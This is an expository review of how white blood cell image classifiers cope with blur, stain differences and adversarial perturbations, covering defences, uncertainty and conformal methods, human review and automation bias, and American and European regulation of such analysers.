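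*Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an entry using stain normalisation reached the top of the WBCBench leaderboard. The entry also gave rare classes more weight in a second stage of training and combined several networks, so its success doesn't show how much the normalisation contributed. Normalisation offers little protection against an attacker, because the formula only rescales a perturbation. Chen and colleagues used C-NMC pictures that were already stain-normalised, and the ordinary network still failed on them.

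A third approach is to start from a network already trained on many kinds of blood smear. Koch, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained such a foundation model, *DinoBloom*, on more than 380,000 pictures from 13 collections. It learned without labels, by matching its descriptions of complete and partly hidden versions of the same picture. They trained a simple classifier on the features from each network and tested it on the Barcelona cells, which were not used to pretrain DinoBloom, and on 21 types of bone marrow cell. Weighted F1 gives common types more weight than balanced accuracy does.

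| Pretrained network | Blood: weighted F1 | Blood: balanced accuracy | Marrow: weighted F1 | Marrow: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (everyday pictures) | 81.3% | 75.4% | 64.1% | 39.6% |
| DINOv2, largest (everyday pictures) | 90.1% | 84.5% | 73.5% | 52.1% |
| DinoBloom, smallest | 90.1% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| DinoBloom, largest | 91.8% | 86.6% | 84.9% | 69.3% |

DinoBloom helped most with balanced accuracy on marrow cells, so rare types seem to benefit from the extra pretraining. The models still did worse on rare types than on common ones, as the gap of about 14 points between the smallest model's two marrow scores shows. On blood cells, DinoBloom outperformed the largest general-purpose network by only about two points.

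These scores come from classifiers trained on labelled cells from the same collections used for testing, so they show only that DinoBloom adapts well to a new laboratory that has labelled some of its own cells. Without such labels, the classifiers that Zamora and colleagues built on DinoBloom failed completely to recognise acute lymphoblastic leukaemia in unfamiliar collections. Koch and colleagues did not test attacks. Anyone can download DinoBloom, so an attacker could use it as a close substitute for a classifier built on it.

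*Neural Cellular Automata for Lightweight, Robust and Explainable Classification of White Blood Cell Images* (Deutges, Sadafi and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural cellular automaton with about 86,000 parameters, compared with 25 million for the convolutional network ResNeXt. It treats the image as a grid of 64 by 64 points and updates it 64 times. Each round updates a random half of the points, applying the same small rule to each point and its immediate neighbours. The random selection helps prevent the network from relying on any single point. The researchers tested both networks on 13 cell types from three laboratories, without retraining them for the new laboratory.

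| Trained on pictures from | Same laboratory: automaton | Same laboratory: ResNeXt | Other two, average: automaton | Other two, average: ResNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 93% | 96% | 34% | 19% |
| Barcelona | 91% | 86% | 23% | 8% |
| A private collection | 88% | 89% | 48% | 33% |

The automaton was usually more accurate on images from a new laboratory, but no laboratory could use a classifier that is right less than half the time. The results also varied a lot between training runs. "Robust" in the title refers to these differences between laboratories, since the team did not test attacks. They reported only overall accuracy, so any loss of accuracy on rare cells is unknown.

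### Choosing a method

The table starts with the ordinary faults a hospital laboratory is most likely to encounter. A developer can combine several of these methods, but should then repeat the tests on the finished classifier.

| Method | Protects against | Cost in clean accuracy and on rare types | What it leaves open | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Blur, noise and colour faults like those in training | Usually small overall, but can harm types identified by fine detail or colour | Unfamiliar faults, attacks | Almost always |
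| Stain normalisation | Slide-wide colour differences | Can hide real colour changes in leukaemic cells | Blur, other differences between laboratories, attacks | Stains vary and a suitable reference is available |
| Pretrained blood-cell model | Some differences between laboratories | Improved rare types in tests, though they still lagged | New laboratories without labelled cells, attacks | The laboratory can label some of its own cells |
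| Neural cellular automaton | Some differences between laboratories | 3 points lower to 5 points higher overall; rare types not reported | Accuracy elsewhere still below 50% on average, attacks | Research, or very limited hardware |
| Adversarial training | Perturbations within the training budget | 2–12 points in one study, probably 14 or more on C-NMC; rare types at particular risk | Larger budgets, stronger attacks, new stains | Someone could alter files before classification, and rare cells are plentiful in training |
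| TRADES | The same, with an adjustable balance | Rises with β; can make errors on rare types stable | The same | The developer can compare recall by type at several values of β |
| Separate normalisation | Reduces the accuracy cost of adversarial training | No significant loss on large X-ray sets, but worse on rare pneumonia | Which setting to use on an unknown picture | Only after an attack test of the setting in use |
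| Autoencoder start (RDMAA) | Weak attacks, probably transferred ones | Gained 4 points overall; rare types not reported | Attacks computed on the defended classifier | Not until someone has run that test |
| Randomised smoothing | Any change within a small Euclidean distance | Large on ImageNet; probably severe for finely granular cells | Faint changes spread over the whole picture, blur, new stains | A proof matters more than speed or fine detail |

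## Catching wrong answers before they reach the report

Even a well-trained classifier mislabels some cells, so a laboratory needs ways to catch errors before a doctor sees them. Software can reject a poor image, flag a cell unlike any in the training set, or withhold an uncertain label. The laboratory can then compare the classifier's totals with the blood analyser's count, and a person can look at the images. A later check can catch an error that an earlier one missed only if the two don't fail for the same reason.

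### Rejecting poor pictures

Software can easily measure some faults in a picture. It can estimate focus by comparing neighbouring pixels, because brightness changes abruptly at the edge of a granule in a sharp picture and gradually in a blurred one. It can also compare the background colour with the laboratory's usual range and check that the whole cell is in the picture. If a picture fails a check, the instrument can photograph the cell again.

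Some pictures are sharp but do not show an intact white cell. *Red and white blood cell morphology characterization and hands-on time analysis* (2022) examined 29,762 cells that the Sysmex DI-60 had labelled as lymphocytes. Reviewers found that 3.6% of them were smudge cells, which have burst. One remedy is to give the classifier a separate class for such images. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* (Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, 2025) did this in CytoData, a set of 4,996 labelled images from a hospital in Cambridge, England.

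In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) examined images in which their networks had focused on the wrong region. They attributed 38% of these cases to stain artefacts, 26% to overlapping cells and 16% to blur. These shares are rough, because the paper reports 110 cases but its other percentages imply only about 48. The list is still a sensible guide to what a quality check should look for.

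A quality check offers little protection against an adversarial perturbation, because changing each pixel by up to 4/255 can leave the cell sharp and its average colour within the normal range.

### Recognising unfamiliar cells

CytoDiffusion, the classifier that Deltadahl and colleagues built, learns what each type of cell looks like as a whole, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only what separates the classes on its list. It classifies cells using a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures.

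1. Compress the picture into a smaller grid of numbers and add random noise, n.
2. Have the network predict that noise once for each cell type on the list, each time with that type as an additional input.
3. Measure the error of each prediction, ‖n − n_c‖², where n_c is the noise predicted for type c.
4. Repeat with fresh noise, dropping types whose errors are clearly larger, until one type is left.

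The idea is that the network predicts the noise best when given the correct cell type. A cell that fits none of the types well is probably unfamiliar.

Deltadahl and colleagues trained CytoDiffusion on a public image collection with all the blasts removed, then tested it on blasts and normal cells. It flagged 90.5% of the blasts as abnormal and correctly passed 96.2% of the normal cells. A vision transformer trained on the same cells flagged only 28.1% of the blasts. This advantage matters because a laboratory will eventually encounter a cell type that its classifier wasn't trained on.

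Wrongly flagging 3.8% of normal cells would produce seven or eight false alarms on a healthy 200-cell smear. The blasts and normal cells also came from the same collection, so the test did not include a new stain or camera. In a new laboratory, a different stain or camera might change how normal cells look and raise the false alarm rate.

CytoDiffusion was also more accurate on pictures from other laboratories, scoring 85.4% in the journal paper, compared with 73.8% for the best ordinary network. The 2024 preprint of the same title, by Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues, gives balanced accuracy for each image set. After training on Raabin-WBC, CytoDiffusion scored 98.4% on pictures from a different microscope and camera, and 85.9% on LISC, where the stain differed as well. The best ordinary network scored 96.9% and 74.4%. CytoDiffusion still misclassified about one in seven LISC cells.

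The main journal paper reports no deliberate attack on CytoDiffusion. The model's resistance to a new stain is little evidence of how it would perform under attack. Because the model adds fresh noise each time it runs, a fair test would need an attack that averages the gradient over many draws of that noise.

### Detecting tampered pictures

Ma and colleagues detected standard attacks on medical images almost perfectly, but those attacks were not designed to avoid detection. PGD, a standard attack, usually keeps raising the classifier's error after the label has changed. It might raise the probability of "lymphocyte" for a blast to 0.9999, although anything above 0.5 would be enough to change the label. This can drive the network's internal values to extremes that unaltered images rarely produce, and a detector can learn to recognise them.

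An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation. Let D be the detector's score, with higher values more suspicious. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

L(x + δ, lymphocyte) + λ · D(x + δ), with |δ_i| ≤ ε,

where L is the loss for the wrong label the attacker wants and λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The attacker can then settle for a lymphocyte probability of, say, 0.8 and use the rest of the budget to make the internal values look normal. Training the detector on these new pictures may help, but the attacker can then compute others against the retrained detector.

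Detection makes the attacker's task harder, because fewer perturbations fool both the classifier and the detector. The added difficulty depends on the system, and measuring it requires an attack aimed at both.

False alarms are a more immediate problem. A laboratory that processes 300 smears of 200 cells a day photographs 60,000 cells. The detector for universal patterns described earlier wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean tissue images. At that rate, it would flag 786 untouched cell images a day, and staff would soon ignore it. Counting flags per smear would be more useful, since an attack on every blast should produce a cluster of flags in the same smear.

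People cannot reliably spot a fabricated picture either. Deltadahl and colleagues showed ten haematology specialists a mixture of real cell images and images generated by CytoDiffusion. The specialists knew that half were synthetic but identified only 52.3% correctly, barely better than guessing. A stored hash would expose a swapped picture even when a haematologist could not detect it.

### Measuring uncertainty

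The simplest form of abstention is to withhold any label whose probability falls below a limit such as 0.9. This catches borderline cells but not confident mistakes. Another approach is to classify the cell with several networks, known as an ensemble, and check whether their labels agree. Monte Carlo dropout gets different answers from a single network by classifying the same image repeatedly, each time switching off a random selection of the network's internal values.

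Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is:

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k · log p_k.

The disagreement between networks is the entropy of their average answer minus the average entropy of their separate answers. Suppose two networks each give a cell a probability of 0.5 for "blast" and 0.5 for "lymphocyte". Both entropies are 0.69, so the disagreement is zero and the cell appears ambiguous. If one network instead gives "blast" 0.99 and the other gives "lymphocyte" 0.99, at least one of them is badly wrong. Their average answer is still 0.5 for each class, but the disagreement is 0.64.

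Mehmood and colleagues combined both methods. They trained three small convolutional networks on 8,975 images of nine cell types, including myeloblasts and lymphoblasts, from about 44 patients. Each network classified every test image 20 times with dropout, and the team averaged the results. On 3,205 images from 16 new patients, accuracy was about 99%, and the average gap between the predicted probabilities and actual accuracy was 2.3 percentage points. The gap fell to 0.8 points after temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one fitted number.

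Some errors had low probabilities, which gave a useful warning. For example, the ensemble labelled a neutrophil with an unsegmented nucleus as a monocyte with a probability of only 0.55. Confident errors were very rare, but they often involved something outside the training set, such as two overlapping cells. This is a serious weakness, because a laboratory most needs a warning when an image is unfamiliar. Deliberate attacks can also produce confident errors, as the transfer attacks by Finlayson and colleagues did.

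CytoDiffusion computes an error for each cell type, and its confidence is the gap between the two smallest errors. On 1,000 test images, its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence, whereas the vision transformer's accuracy did not rise steadily at high confidence. CytoDiffusion's confidence also predicted individual experts' performance more accurately than the experts' own average confidence did. Deltadahl and colleagues describe this as outperforming human experts, but the experts could choose from only four levels of confidence, which may have put them at a disadvantage, and the correct answer was the experts' consensus.

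A second model of a different kind can also check the result. Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, paired a neural network with a random forest (a collection of decision trees) that used measurements such as the roundness of the nucleus, the number of lobes and the colour of the cytoplasm. They suggest looking more closely at a cell when the two models' probabilities for the chosen class differ by more than 0.1. They based this limit on the spread among cells that both models classified correctly, not on how many errors it would catch.

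A small perturbation can hardly change the area of a nucleus, so this check might also make an attack harder. But a neural network helps outline the nucleus, and an attacker could target that network too. The forest was also trained to copy the main network's answers, so it may repeat some of its mistakes. The study included only normal cell types, so it did not test whether the check would catch a missed blast.

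### Answering with a set of classes

Conformal prediction lets a classifier output a set of classes instead of one. The sets contain the correct class at a rate the laboratory chooses, called the coverage. The basic method has four steps.

1. Take n labelled cells that played no part in training. These are the calibration cells.
2. Give each one a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to its correct class.
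3. Sort the scores from low to high. For a coverage of 90%, find the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, and call it q.
4. For a new cell, answer with every class that has a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose nine calibration cells have scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.60. The position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.60, and the threshold is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Three new cells would then receive these answers.

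| Lymphocyte | Blast | Monocyte | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Lymphocyte |
| 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | Lymphocyte or blast |
| 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | Empty set |

The laboratory can accept the first answer and send the other two cells to a person.

If a new cell comes from the same source as the nine calibration cells, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The correct class is left out of the set only if that score is the highest, which has at most a one in ten chance of happening. This guarantee holds even if the classifier is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor classifier produces larger or less useful sets.

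This reasoning requires the cells to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new stain breaks this condition. If it lowers the probability of the correct class below 0.40 for four cells in ten, coverage falls to 60%, and the method does not detect the drop. An attack is worse because it can make a wrong answer look like the safest kind. If a perturbation gives a blast a probability of 0.98 for "lymphocyte" and 0.01 for "blast", the method will return "lymphocyte" alone.

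If a laboratory reports the set of all classes whose probability is above a threshold, it could allow for an attack by lowering that threshold by the largest drop in probability that a permitted perturbation can cause. For an undefended network, that drop may be close to 1, so the set would have to contain every class. For a smoothed classifier, the drop has a proven limit, but only for very small changes to the image.

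Coverage is also an average over all cells. If 20 of 1,000 cells are blasts, the sets could leave out the correct class for every blast and still have 98% coverage. Calibrating each class separately prevents this, but 95% coverage for blasts requires at least 19 calibration blasts, and preferably many more from different patients.

### How conformal prediction did on white cells

Mehmood and colleagues aimed for coverages of 95%, 90% and 80%, and achieved 94.2%, 89.7% and 79.7% on their own test patients. Shortfalls this small could easily be due to chance. A bigger concern is that the 1,282 calibration images came from only about six patients. Cells from one patient resemble each other, so the calibration set contained much less independent information than 1,282 images from different patients would.

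None of the sets in this test contained more than one class. At the 80% setting, about 20% of the sets lacked the correct class. Since the classifier was wrong on only 1% to 2.4% of the images, depending on which of the paper's figures is right, most of those sets must have been empty. Aiming for low coverage with an accurate classifier therefore discards many correct answers.

The team then tested the classifier on 2,000 normal cells from Raabin-WBC, where its accuracy was 94%. They recalibrated the method on half of the images and tested it on the other half.

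| Target coverage | Achieved | Empty sets | One class | Two or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.6% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 6.4% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 9.8% | 84.0% | 6.2% |
| 80% | 80.4% | 19.6% | 76.4% | 4.0% |

In every row, the achieved coverage and the share of empty sets add up to 100%, so every non-empty set contained the correct class. This would mean the method caught all the errors, and at the 95% setting it sent 11.8% of cells to a person.

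The figures reported for this result are inconsistent. A prediction set can contain two classes only if the threshold is 0.5 or lower, so an empty set means that the highest probability was below 0.5. At the 80% setting, 196 of the 1,000 test images had empty sets. According to the paper's calibration plot, fewer than half of such low-confidence answers were correct, which implies at least 98 errors among those images. Yet the classifier made only 119 errors on all 2,000 images, so a random half should contain about 60.

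The original threshold also gave 94.1% coverage on Raabin-WBC without recalibration, which Mehmood and colleagues took as a sign that the threshold carries over to other laboratories. But Raabin-WBC has no blasts, and the team had removed the two blast classes from the possible answers, so the test could not show whether the classifier would miss a blast or mistake a normal lymphocyte for one. The team acknowledges that it did not fully test severely unfamiliar images. It also did not test adversarial attacks.

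### Comparing the totals with the blood analyser

The automated blood analyser provides an independent check because it doesn't use the photographs. If it reports 30% lymphocytes, sampling variation alone would put about 95% of 200-cell smear counts between 24% and 36%. If the image classifier reports 50%, something is probably wrong with the smear, the photographs or one of the instruments.

This check works best for faults that affect many cells. If a patient has 5% blasts and the classifier labels them all as lymphocytes, the lymphocyte share rises only from 30% to 35%, which is within the expected range. With 20% blasts, it would rise to 50%. But the analyser cannot classify blasts either, and if it also counts them as lymphocytes, the two lymphocyte percentages will agree even though both are wrong. A laboratory should therefore check the analyser's warning flags as well as its percentages,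 although the flags missed 9 of the 17 low-count samples with blasts described earlier.

The analyser's total white cell count can also indicate when the camera's results may be unreliable. Zhao, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of the digital morphology analyser Sysmex DI-60*, compared the DI-60 with manual counts on 166 smears. The differences were largest when the white cell count was below 1.5 × 10⁹ or above 30 × 10⁹ per litre. The researchers consider manual counting indispensable for those samples.

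### What expert review corrects

Zhao and colleagues also compared the DI-60's proposals with the results after an expert corrected them. Of the 166 smears, 116 came from patients, 46 of whom had acute leukaemia. The first two columns of figures show how well the software detected whether a smear contained each cell type, judged against the expert's corrected results. The last column shows the agreement between the corrected results and a manual count, where 1 is perfect.

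| Cell type | Sensitivity before review | Specificity before review | Agreement with manual count after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blasts | 93.9% | 89.7% | 0.96 |
| Variant lymphocytes | 76.7% | 86.7% | 0.78 |
| Immature granulocytes | 68.9% | 90.9% | 0.74 |
| Plasma cells | 100% | 74.9% | 0.27 |

The blast figures are consistent with the software detecting blasts on 46 of the 49 smears that had them and raising false alarms on 12 of the other 117. The expert therefore appears to have found blasts on three smears where the software had proposed none. Sensitivity after review could not be measured in the same way, because the reviewed result was the reference. If both the software and the expert missed every blast on a smear, the result would have counted as correct.

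The manual count gives a more independent comparison. The DI-60's share of blasts was on average 4.36 percentage points lower than in the manual count before review, and 1.55 points lower after it. The reviewer may have missed some blasts, or the camera may not have photographed them.

### What a reviewer sees

*Deep Learning in Hematology* (2024) describes a technician verifying the software's proposed labels on a screen. If the software has labelled a blast as a lymphocyte, the blast appears among dozens of real lymphocytes. Like them, it has a round, purple nucleus, and it may have only a thin rim of blue cytoplasm. A reviewer who looks closely can see the finer chromatin and the nucleolus, but nothing marks the image as unusual.

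Such errors are also rare. In the 2022 study of the DI-60, reviewers reclassified about 0.1% of the cells in the lymphocyte group as blasts, so a reviewer would look at roughly 1,000 pictures to find one. The true rate may be higher, since any blast the reviewers overlooked still counted as a lymphocyte. The reviewers moved 88.1% of the cells that the software had labeled as bands into the ordinary neutrophil group. People clearly overrule the software when they expect it to be wrong, but that doesn't show they would catch a rare error in a group that the software nearly always labels correctly.

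Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The closest test of this bias in pathology is *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), in which pathologists classified liver cancers with and without a model's help.

| Cases | Without the model | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
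| Difficult | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The fall to 31% on difficult cases is alarming, but it probably overstates the bias, because the 76% figure covers all the difficult cases and the ones the model got wrong may also have been the hardest for people.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, a much higher error rate than a reviewer would see among lymphocytes.

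The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the feedback, which may have protected them. A white-cell laboratory could try something similar by having staff label a mixed sample of pictures from all the groups without seeing the software's proposals.

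None of these experiments used blood cells, and there is little evidence even in pathology. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) notes that most earlier studies did not examine whether pathologists judged independently when the model was wrong. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) calls the risk "incompletely characterised".

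Showing reviewers why the software chose a label may not be enough to help them catch its mistakes. Mehmood and colleagues gave three haematopathologists heat maps of the regions that had influenced their classifier. In 6 of 15 cases where the classifier was wrong, the map left the expert's trust unchanged or increased it. Trust fell in the other nine, although the paper's overall figures show a fall in only about two of all 150 cases. The experts reported how the maps affected their trust after learning the correct label, so the maps might be less useful in practice.

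### How much work abstention creates

Suppose a laboratory processes 300 smears a day, with 200 cells on each, and the classifier abstains on 5% of cells. Staff then have to label

300 × 200 × 0.05 = 3,000 cells.

At three seconds each, this takes 2.5 hours. An abstention rate of 5% is realistic, since the DI-60 left about 6% of cells unidentified in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where most smears came from ill patients. The next table applies the same arithmetic to other rates.

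| What staff review | Share of cells | Cells a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cells that CytoDiffusion wrongly flags | 3.8% | 2,280 | 1.9 |
| Abstentions in the example above | 5% | 3,000 | 2.5 |
| Empty and multi-class sets on Raabin-WBC, 95% target | 11.8% | 7,080 | 5.9 |
| Every cell | 100% | 60,000 | 50 |

Reviewing every cell for three seconds would take more than six people working eight-hour days. In practice, reviewers glance over a whole group of pictures at once, which is quicker but makes a misplaced blast easier to miss.

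CytoDiffusion took an average of 1.8 seconds per image, so 60,000 images would take 30 hours on similar hardware. A laboratory could reduce this time by running the model on several processors or using it only for selected smears.

Abstention would save staff time, but the accepted labels could still be wrong. If 1% of the 57,000 accepted labels were wrong, 570 errors a day would go through without review. For now, it is safer to use abstention to decide which cells reviewers see first. The software could show the uncertain cells at the top of the screen, together with the cells labelled as lymphocytes or monocytes that have the highest predicted probability of being blasts, and staff would still review the rest.

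The workload would also be uneven. A smear from a patient with leukaemia might produce dozens of abstentions, and one from a healthy person only a few. If a bad batch of stain makes the classifier abstain on half of all cells, staff would face 25 hours of work in one day. The laboratory should then stop and correct the staining problem before anyone starts labelling.

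## What regulators and laboratory standards require

Reviewing every cell takes a lot of staff time, but an American laboratory that skipped the review would be using its instrument for a purpose the regulator has not cleared. Neither the United States nor the European Union sets a minimum accuracy for white-cell classifiers on blurred, unfamiliar or attacked images. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, but the relevant article will not apply to diagnostic software until 2 August 2028.

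### American rules for cell-locating devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates digital morphology analysers as medical devices. The entry *Automated cell-locating device* in the Code of Federal Regulations dates from 1980, long before these analysers used neural networks. It defines a device that finds blood cells on a smear, "allowing the operator to identify and classify each cell according to type". It puts these devices in Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and gives no accuracy figures.

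FDA's *Product Classification* database lists the route to market as a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA decision summary for CellaVision's DM96 with red-cell software lists a light microscope as one of the comparison devices. For Scopio's X100 analysers, Innolitics, which republishes FDA summaries, lists a comparison study with 1,200 smears and six investigators. Such a study can show that a technologist gets much the same differential with the analyser as with a microscope. It does not measure how the classifier would handle an altered image, and a new analyser can be equivalent to an older one that is just as vulnerable to such alterations.

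All the cleared uses depend on a trained person. The FDA summary for the DC-1 specifies that a skilled operator verifies each suggested class. The DM96 summary has the same condition and limits the instrument to samples that an automated cell counter has flagged as abnormal. Scopio's device "assists a qualified technologist".

A classifier that released results by itself would no longer fit the 1980 definition. Its manufacturer might have to use the separate category for automated differential cell counters, or ask the FDA to create a new one. For those counters, the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) makes FDA's *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document* a "special control", which means manufacturers must address the issues in it. The document includes counters that flag or classify immature and abnormal cells, and has headings on accuracy, precision and software validation. It was written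 for analysers that mostly measure cells electrically or optically, so it does not fit a neural network that classifies photographs well.

### FDA guidance on AI, planned changes and security

Most FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions. The FDA issued the most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025, and it was still marked "Not for implementation" in July 2026. The final version is on the agency's B-list, which holds guidance it intends to publish if resources allow.

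The FDA draft recommends testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant subgroups. Its cybersecurity section names "model evasion", meaning inputs crafted to make a model answer wrongly, but the draft specifies no attack, perturbation budget or pass mark. An appendix gives an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model does and how well. A useful card for a white-cell classifier would give recall for blasts and for abnormal promyelocytes, separately for each stain and camera.

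FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how a manufacturer can get future changes to a model authorised in advance. The plan describes each change, the tests the new version must pass, and the risks. For example, a manufacturer that expects to retrain its classifier for a new stain could commit to testing it on slides from 100 new patients and releasing it only if recall for blasts is at least 0.90. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer has to follow it or, in general, make a new submission. This is the closest the American system comes to a numerical robustness threshold, but the manufacturer proposes the number and could also choose to include accuracy under PGD.

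Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of software components. The FDA's final guidance on cybersecurity also recommends threat modelling, penetration testing and testing with malformed inputs. Malformed inputs are a poor substitute for adversarial ones, because a picture of a blast is still a valid file after every pixel has been changed by up to 4/255. A manufacturer would find the problem only if its threat model included someone altering pictures before classification. Hashes and access controls, alongside an attack test, would then be reasonable evidence that the manufacturer had addressed the threat.

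### Risk classes and Article 15 in Europe

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) sorts tests and their software into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D, based on the purpose the manufacturer states. Class C includes devices for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer, and Class B includes devices that no other rule covers. A classifier sold for routine differentials would therefore probably be in Class B, and one sold to detect leukaemia would probably be in Class C.

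The software's class is open to some argument, because a laboratory instrument is normally Class A and software that only drives an instrument takes the instrument's class. But proposing a type for each cell seems to go well beyond driving the camera. A laboratory can check a particular product's class by asking for the manufacturer's declaration of conformity, which states it.

An independent organisation called a notified body must assess whether Class B and C devices conform to the IVDR. The manufacturer needs evidence of analytical and clinical performance, which for a white-cell classifier means recall and precision by cell type, repeat runs of the same smears, and comparisons with expert counts. The IVDR also requires reliable software and protection against unauthorised access, but does not mention adversarial examples or set a numerical threshold for robustness.

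The need for a notified body also matters under the AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the listed product laws, which include the IVDR, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need third-party assessment. Most AI diagnostics meet both conditions. The Act no longer treats software used only for convenience or user assistance as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. A manufacturer would have a weak case for calling a pre-classifier user assistance, because the software can hide blasts. The exclusion applies only to safety components, so it would not help if the software were itself the diagnostic product.

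Article 15 of the AI Act deals with accidental and deliberate failures separately. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which would include blur and lamp drift. They must also resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their outputs. These defences must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Differences between laboratories come mainly under Article 10, which requires data suited to the setting where the system will be used.

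The manufacturer has to choose the tests and justify them, because none of these requirements specifies PGD, AutoAttack or a budget of 4/255. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the manufacturer tested the system. The results of the degradation tests and attacks described earlier would be good evidence. If the analyser classifies each cell as it photographs it and never accepts outside files, the manufacturer might instead argue that an attack on the images is barely possible and rely mainly on access controls.

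The notified body can test such an argument by asking for more evidence or running its own tests. If all other reasonable means have failed, it can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, which a hospital laboratory cannot do.

### Which European date applies

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed the AI Act's timetable but did not change the wording of Article 15. The article applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. It applies from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, to AI in products covered by the safety laws the Act lists, including diagnostics.

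The European Parliament wanted diagnostics and other regulated products to follow their own product laws, with only a few articles of the AI Act applying directly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the final text took this approach only for machinery. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects its members to check compliance with the AI Act and the device rules in a single procedure. It also warns that a one-year extension is too short, because governments have done little since 2024 to set up the system for designating notified bodies under the Act.

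Even after August 2028, many analysers will be exempt. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A laboratory could therefore buy an analyser in 2030 that nobody has assessed against Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

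The exemption gives manufacturers a reason to leave a fragile model as it is, because retraining it to cope with blur or resist attacks might count as a significant change and trigger the full assessment.

The European Union may also narrow Article 15 before it takes effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where product laws already provide equal protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The Commission has not yet decided, but the IVDR's protection against adversarial examples would be hard to call equivalent because the regulation does not mention them. Another new provision treats products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, as meeting Article 15's security requirements. This does not help makers of diagnostics, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes their products.

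The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would go further by amending the device and diagnostic laws and the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the proposal would take diagnostics out of the AI Act's default high-risk scope. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the Parliament's public health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both sets of rules on 3 December 2026. The committee wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices instead. Its position is not law, so the date remains 2 August 2028.

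### The laboratory's own duties

Regulatory approval of an analyser does not show that it works with a particular laboratory's stain and patients. In the United States, the federal laboratory rules known as CLIA require a laboratory to verify a cleared test before reporting patient results. The laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's accuracy, precision and reportable range, and that the normal ranges suit its patients. For a white-cell analyser, this means comparing reviewed results with expert manual counts on local smears, including some with blasts, and scanning some smears several times. CLIA does not specify how many smears to use or require tests with degraded or adversarially altered images.

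A laboratory that modifies a cleared test must establish the test's performance itself, including sensitivity and specificity, instead of confirming the manufacturer's claims. Releasing the software's labels without review is one such modification.

Many laboratories follow ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, because an accreditor or national law requires it. The standard calls for laboratories to verify methods before using them, and to validate more fully any methods they have designed or modified. A European hospital that builds a classifier for its own use can avoid review by a notified body if it meets the IVDR's conditions, which include following ISO 15189 or the equivalent national rules. The classifier may then fall outside the AI Act's high-risk class, so the software that gets the least outside scrutiny could also have the fewest legal duties.

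The AI Act already requires European laboratories to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use, although the Omnibus makes clear that they do not have to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Training operators with examples of blasts that the software had misclassified as lymphocytes would be sensible evidence of such measures. From August 2028, a laboratory using a high-risk system will also have to follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training.

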